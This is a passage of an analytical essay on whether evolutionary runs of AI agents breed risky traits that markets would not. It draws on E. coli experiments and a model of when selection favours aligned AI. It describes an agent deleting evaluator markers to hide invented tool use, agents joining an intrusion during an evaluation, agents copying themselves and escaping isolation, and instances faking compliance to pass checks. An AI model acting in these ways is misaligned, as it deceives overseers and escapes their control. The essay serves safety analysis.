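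Developers can isolate a run from the outside world more easily than they can isolate a product. A coding agent can work on test problems without internet access, but an assistant that books flights needs it. For products, Rana and Singh's bans on agents acquiring cloud computers by themselves or deploying themselves without supervision are more practical. These bans would also help if an agent escaped from an isolated run, because it would need a computer to operate on. But cloud companies would have to enforce them too, since the escaped agent might ignore its developer's rules.

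Independent logs of risky actions are useful in both settings, because an agent cannot edit them to hide what it did. Rana and Singh also propose testing whether an agent still accepts shutdown in unfamiliar situations. A developer can use these tests before releasing a product or during a run. But a run that breeds only from agents that pass could select for evasion, as happened in Avida. Keeping some shutdown tests out of the selection process would give a more reliable check.

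The operators of a laboratory run can change the selection pressures by rewriting the evaluator, for example to penalise agents that exceed their permissions, and see the effect within days. No one has that control over what customers want in a market, though fines and refunds can make a harmful trait less profitable.

The ban on releasing self-replicating agents would not affect most evolutionary runs, because their agents reproduce only inside the run. It would stop agents from going on to copy themselves autonomously outside the run, provided that operators follow the ban and their isolation holds. *Getting Back to Nature* reviews domesticated animals and plants that have returned to the wild, and their breeders seldom planned the release.

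## Would markets produce the same traits anyway?

OpenAI's flattering update came from ordinary product development, without an evolutionary run. A developer who wants to continue such runs could generalise from this case and argue that competition would soon produce whatever the runs produce. For the argument to show that runs add almost no risk, four claims have to be true:

1. Runs and markets favour the same traits.
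2. Markets would produce those traits soon enough that the difference in timing does not matter.
3. Traits bred in a run reach the outside world only through the market.
4. Runs do no other harm.

If only the claim about timing is false, laboratory evolution runs just concentrate the risk that markets would create anyway, though they may cause a lot of harm sooner. If any of the other claims is false, the runs may also create a risk that markets would not.

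### Convergence and contingency

The best reason to expect markets to produce the same traits is that developers usually choose an evaluator to get something they can use or sell. A run that scores coding agents on real software problems favours agents that solve them, and so do paying customers. Separate lineages also often evolve similar traits, which biologists call convergence. Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018) explain in *Contingency and determinism in evolution* that an environment may have only a few very good solutions, which natural selection could find almost every time. But the outcome can also depend on chance events, such as the order in which mutations appear, and biologists call this dependence on history contingency.

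A long experiment on the gut bacterium *E. coli* has produced both. In 1988 Richard Lenski started 12 populations from two almost identical strains. Every day, his laboratory moves 1% of each population to a fresh flask with a little glucose, where the bacteria go through about 6.7 generations before the food runs out. Lenski reports in *What is adaptation by natural selection?* (2017) that a typical population became about 70% fitter than its ancestor over 50,000 generations, while the fitness of two typical populations differed by only a few percent. In populations with normal mutation rates, more than half of the mutations that altered a protein were in 2% of the genes. But two populations rarely had exactly the same mutation.

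The flasks also contain citrate, at about 12 times the concentration of the glucose. *E. coli* normally can't feed on citrate when oxygen is present. After about 31,500 generations, one population evolved a weak ability to do so, and by 33,000 generations its descendants could use all the citrate and had taken over the flask. None of the other 11 populations had evolved the ability by 66,000 generations, although billions of mutations had occurred in each.

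According to The Scientist's *Similar Data, Different Conclusions*, Lenski's team attributed the 15-year delay to earlier mutations that gave no visible advantage but later made citrate use possible. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment is contingent on maintaining adaptive potential*, tested this by inserting the key genetic change into the ancestor and 23 later strains from the same population. The change seemed to raise the ancestor's fitness by about 1%, but it made 11 of the later strains less fit, five of them by more than 20%. Leon and colleagues conclude that citrate use could not spread early because other mutations offered larger gains, and that some of those mutations then made it harmful. It succeeded only after further mutations had removed this harmful effect and competition had slowed.

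Other researchers evolved bacteria that could use citrate within weeks. Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016), in *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection Requires citT and dctA*, kept bacteria for long periods on citrate alone or with a little glucose or glycerol added. They obtained 46 separate citrate-using mutants. The first of the necessary mutations took as few as 12 generations, and those that improved the ability came within 100. One mutant descended from a strain that Lenski had used. It evolved with the same amounts of glucose and citrate as in his experiment, but was transferred every week instead of every day.

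Roth and Maisnier-Patin (2016), in *Reinterpreting Long-Term Evolution Experiments*, therefore ask whether intermittent selection, rather than history, caused the long delay. According to Sandwalk (2016), Blount and Lenski wrote a critique of the rapid-evolution paper, so the interpretation is disputed. But both sides agree that the ability took 15 years to evolve in one experiment and weeks in another.

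For AI, the experiment suggests that runs and markets could produce similar general abilities but differ in rare traits that take several steps to evolve. It also suggests that a trait the market rewards only weakly or occasionally could appear much sooner in a run that constantly selects for it. This is the best objection to the claim that runs and markets favour the same traits, and it also casts doubt on the claim about timing.

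But the experiment doesn't show how likely markets are to converge. Lenski's bacteria mutated at random in separate flasks, so each population had to evolve a trait on its own. AI firms design their changes and imitate one another, so one firm's discovery can spread to the rest. If each of 12 firms has an independent 5% chance of discovering a profitable trick within a year, the chance that at least one discovers it is 46%. If the others can copy it, all 12 may soon have it. Researchers also have only one AI market to observe, so they can't restart it 12 times and count how often the same trait appears.

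### How soon is soon enough?

Rapid imitation is the best support for the claim about timing, since open models are only months behind the best closed ones and many firms are searching at once.

But this evidence concerns abilities that firms are trying to build. We can infer little from it about a trait that nobody wants, or one that needs several steps with no commercial value of their own. Intense competition could even delay such a trait, as it delayed citrate use, because firms may keep choosing quick improvements that don't lead to the trait.

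How much a delay matters also depends on how people use it. A new kind of attack that arrives four months early could be serious if a defence takes a year to develop. But a lead of several years may hardly matter if companies already test for the trait and can remove it in a day.

### Routes around the market

The system that wins a laboratory run usually has to become a product before it reaches the world, and customers may refuse it. This is the best support for the claim that traits reach the world only through the market.

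A firm can use the winner internally, without customers choosing it, as Google did with AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule. Researchers can also publish an evolved agent's code. And agents can act on the outside world during testing. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) recounts the 2026 OpenAI evaluation in which about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part in an intrusion into Hugging Face's systems. This was not an evolutionary run, but an evolutionary run that gave its agents similar access could have the same problem.

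The claim that runs do no other harm is easiest to defend for small, isolated runs whose operators delete the losing variants. But if the operators publish their method, other people can repeat it with a worse evaluator or weaker isolation. Runs that speed up AI development also leave less time for safety work, even if no harmful trait evolves. However, a run that finds weaknesses before release can prevent harm, so its side effects may be good on balance.

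### Three traits

The argument that markets would produce the same traits anyway works well for some traits and badly for others.

| Trait | Do markets favour it too? | Would it come soon? | Does it need the market to spread? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering users | Yes | It already has | Mostly |
| Cheating one particular evaluator | Only the general habit | Probably never in that exact form | Usually |
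| Securing its own copying | In some forms | Unknown | Not necessarily |

**Flattery.** Firms already train assistants on users' approval, which is partly why the GPT-4o update became more flattering. An evolution run that scored assistants by the approval of simulated users would select for much the same trait. It could still increase the harm, because it could try thousands of ways to flatter before a product test had collected a week of ratings. If the run also penalised flattery that its evaluator noticed, it might produce a subtler kind than the one OpenAI withdrew within days. Such runs would make an existing trait more effective, so restricting them alone would leave most of the problem in place. Testing for flattery before release would help whether an assistant came from an evolution run or ordinary training.

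**Cheating one evaluator.** An agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine deleted the markers used to detect invented tool use. Customers' software has no such markers, so a market would not favour this exact trick. The trick is therefore specific to the run, but it is nearly harmless in itself because there is nothing for it to remove elsewhere.

The exploit could do harm indirectly in two ways. A developer might believe the score and release an agent that still makes up test results. The agent might also have acquired a broader habit of tampering with whatever checks its work. Markets can produce that habit too, because firms advertise their benchmark scores and buyers read them. Researchers could test whether the run made the habit worse by giving the evolved agent and its ancestors an unfamiliar task with a different kind of log, then comparing how often each tampers with the log. If the rates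 are equal, the exploit adds little marginal risk beyond the misleading score.

**Securing its own copying.** An agent might make itself hard to remove, save copies of itself, or favour its own descendants when it helps choose the next generation. Markets reward the mildest version of this. For example, users' attachment to GPT-4o kept it in ChatGPT for another six months. But few customers would pay for an assistant that copied itself onto other people's computers, and its developer would have legal and commercial reasons to prevent such copying.

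An ordinary run does not reward self-copying either, because a program copies the agents according to their scores. An agent that saved an extra copy of itself would gain nothing unless that copy could also leave successors. Self-copying is rewarded when agents can influence reproduction, for example by changing the rule for choosing parents. Whether a run favours self-copying more than a market does therefore depends on how much of the copying its designers leave to the agents.

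Like citrate use, independent copying may require several steps that are useless on their own. An agent would need access to its own code and model, a computer to run them on, and a way to keep that computer running. Coding agents learn some of these skills for ordinary work, so both laboratory runs and markets may well produce agents that can copy themselves independently. But there is little evidence on how soon a market would produce agents that tend to do so without permission.

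An agent with this trait would also not need customers to spread. Of the three traits, this one fits the "merely concentrates" argument worst and could do the most damage, but researchers have the least evidence for it from real runs.

### How runs and markets affect each other

In practice, the runs and the market influence each other, but the four claims assume that the market would develop the same way without the runs.

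Competition gives developers a reason to do evolutionary runs. If a run finds a better agent or cuts the cost of training, the firm can lower its prices or spend the savings on more research, which gives its rivals a reason to do their own runs. In their paper on the speed of adaptation, Lo and Zhao show that the best number of variants to try rises as search becomes cheaper. Revenue from a successful product could therefore lead to larger runs by paying for more computing power. They mention AIDE², an AI research agent that repeatedly rewrites its own code and evaluates the results. A better agent of this kind would be useful both as a product and as a tool for building its successor.

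Commercial products also become starting points for new evolutionary runs. The agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine were built around commercial language models, which stayed the same throughout each run. If such a model has learned from its users to flatter people, every agent in the run starts with that tendency. The run can evolve code that restrains the flattery, but selection can't replace the model with a less flattering one, because all the variants share the same model.

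Finally, a release can either remove a bred trait or spread it. Suppose that in each run, agents with a harmful trait leave three times as many successors as agents without it. A release test then catches a fraction $q$ of the harmful agents, and the agents that pass become the parents of the next run. Each round multiplies the ratio of harmful to harmless agents by

$$3(1-q)$$

If the test catches 60% of the harmful agents, the ratio is multiplied by 1.2 each round, and the trait's share rises from 1% to about 6% in ten rounds. If the test catches 70%, the ratio is multiplied by 0.9 each round, and the share falls to about 0.35%. The test has to catch at least two thirds of the harmful agents to stop the trait from spreading. The test may also become less effective, since the agents that pass are more likely to have a version of the trait that it can't detect.

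This feedback makes it harder to judge whether markets would have produced a trait anyway. Suppose firms that never did an evolutionary run start selling agents with a harmful trait in 2028. Those firms may have trained on the answers of an evolved agent, copied its methods, or shortened their own testing to keep up with it, so the trait's appearance in their agents would not show that the runs made no difference. To use the market as a baseline, an analyst would have to trace where the trait came from and leave out the cases that began in a run.

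### When would selection favour helpful AI?

The traits a market favours can also change as AI systems become less dependent on people. Lo and Zhao study this in a November 2026 draft, using a coexistence model to examine when natural selection would favour AI behaviour that benefits humans.

Each AI instance in the model has a fixed amount of computing power. An "aligned" instance spends a fraction $c$ of its resources on serving humans, while a "self-directed" one spends everything on making more copies. Each lineage inherits a probability of behaving in the aligned way. In normal times, self-directed instances leave more successors.

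Each AI generation also has a probability $p$ of a shared failure, such as a fault in the weights or infrastructure that all instances of a lineage use. Humans then help restore aligned instances with probability $s$ and self-directed ones with probability $1-s$. The lineage can also partly restore itself. Let $h_H$ be the number of successors that human help adds for each instance it reaches, and $h_A$ the number that the lineage secures by itself.

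Aligned behaviour works like insurance, because it costs something in normal times but pays off after a failure. If people provide no other rewards, the share of aligned behaviour that selection favours is

$$f_A^* = \frac{p}{c} - \frac{(1-p)(1-s)}{2s-1} - \frac{(1-p)\,h_A/h_H}{2s-1}$$

when $s$ is above one half, with results below 0 counted as 0 and results above 1 as 1. The first term is the value of the insurance. The second subtracts for human help that goes to self-directed instances by mistake, and the third for the lineage's ability to restore itself.

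Suppose a failure happens in 2% of generations and aligned behaviour costs 10% of an instance's resources. With perfect targeting and no self-restoration, selection favours aligned behaviour 20% of the time. If humans target correctly only 90% of the time, this falls to about 8%, and below a targeting accuracy of about 86% it falls to zero. It also falls to zero, even with perfect targeting, once a lineage can restore itself about 20% as well as humans can. At 95% accuracy, this happens at about 13%. A growing AI population could reach this level of self-restoration relative to human help without any better technology, because each instance would get a smaller share of that help.

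Rewards in normal times can do much more. At 90% accuracy, a reward worth 12.5% of an instance's normal output reaches aligned instances often enough to make up for the 10% of output they lose by helping. Selection then favours aligned behaviour all the time. Paying customers could provide these rewards if they can tell which systems actually help them.

Punishing self-directed behaviour is less reliable. In another example, Lo and Zhao assume that evaluators misjudge one instance in ten, that real compliance reduces an instance's successors by 10%, and that faking it reduces them by 15%. Real compliance does best if the penalty removes between about 12% and 56% of an instance's successors. Under a weaker penalty, self-directed instances leave the most successors. Under a harsher one, fakers do, because the penalty also falls on compliant instances that the evaluators misjudge, while fakers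 always pass in this example.

Alignment established through restrictions can erode once the restrictions end. If humans then give no rewards and restore all instances alike, helping reduces the reproduction of aligned lineages and brings them no benefit. If that reduction is 5% per AI generation, failures are rare, and there are 50 AI generations per human generation, the ratio of fully aligned to self-directed instances falls to about 8% of its original value within one human generation.

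Erosion is much slower if humans continue to favour aligned instances. In three simulated cases, the average aligned share stayed at 87% or more during the first human generation but eventually settled between 20% and 48%. It typically took 12 to 45 human generations to get close to those levels. People could therefore see reassuring behaviour long after the incentives had become too weak to maintain it.

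Selection in the model can spread only types that already exist. If no fully self-directed lineage is left when the restrictions end, the population shifts towards the least aligned type that remains. An evolutionary run could produce a less aligned type, which the market might then spread.

These results depend on strong assumptions. The model assumes that instances of the same lineage act independently, although real ones may coordinate. If they all always did the same thing, selection would generally favour either full alignment or none. The model also leaves out AI systems that plan ahead and the firms that develop and deploy AI, so it describes a future with much less human control over copying than there is today.

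Lo and Zhao have not fitted the model to data. They drew 400,000 random combinations of parameters from ranges they chose for illustration, with no self-restoration and no rewards in normal times. Selection favoured enough aligned behaviour for human survival in only 2.4% of them. Adding a reward of 20% raised this to 36.4%, and using more favourable ranges for four parameters instead raised it to 99.7%. As they point out, these figures are not probabilities of what will happen. They know of no record of shared failures from which to estimate $p$, and nobody can estimate $s$ from existing data either. AI companies could start collecting relevant data by recording which systems they restore first after a large failure, and whether those systems had served people better than the ones they left switched off.
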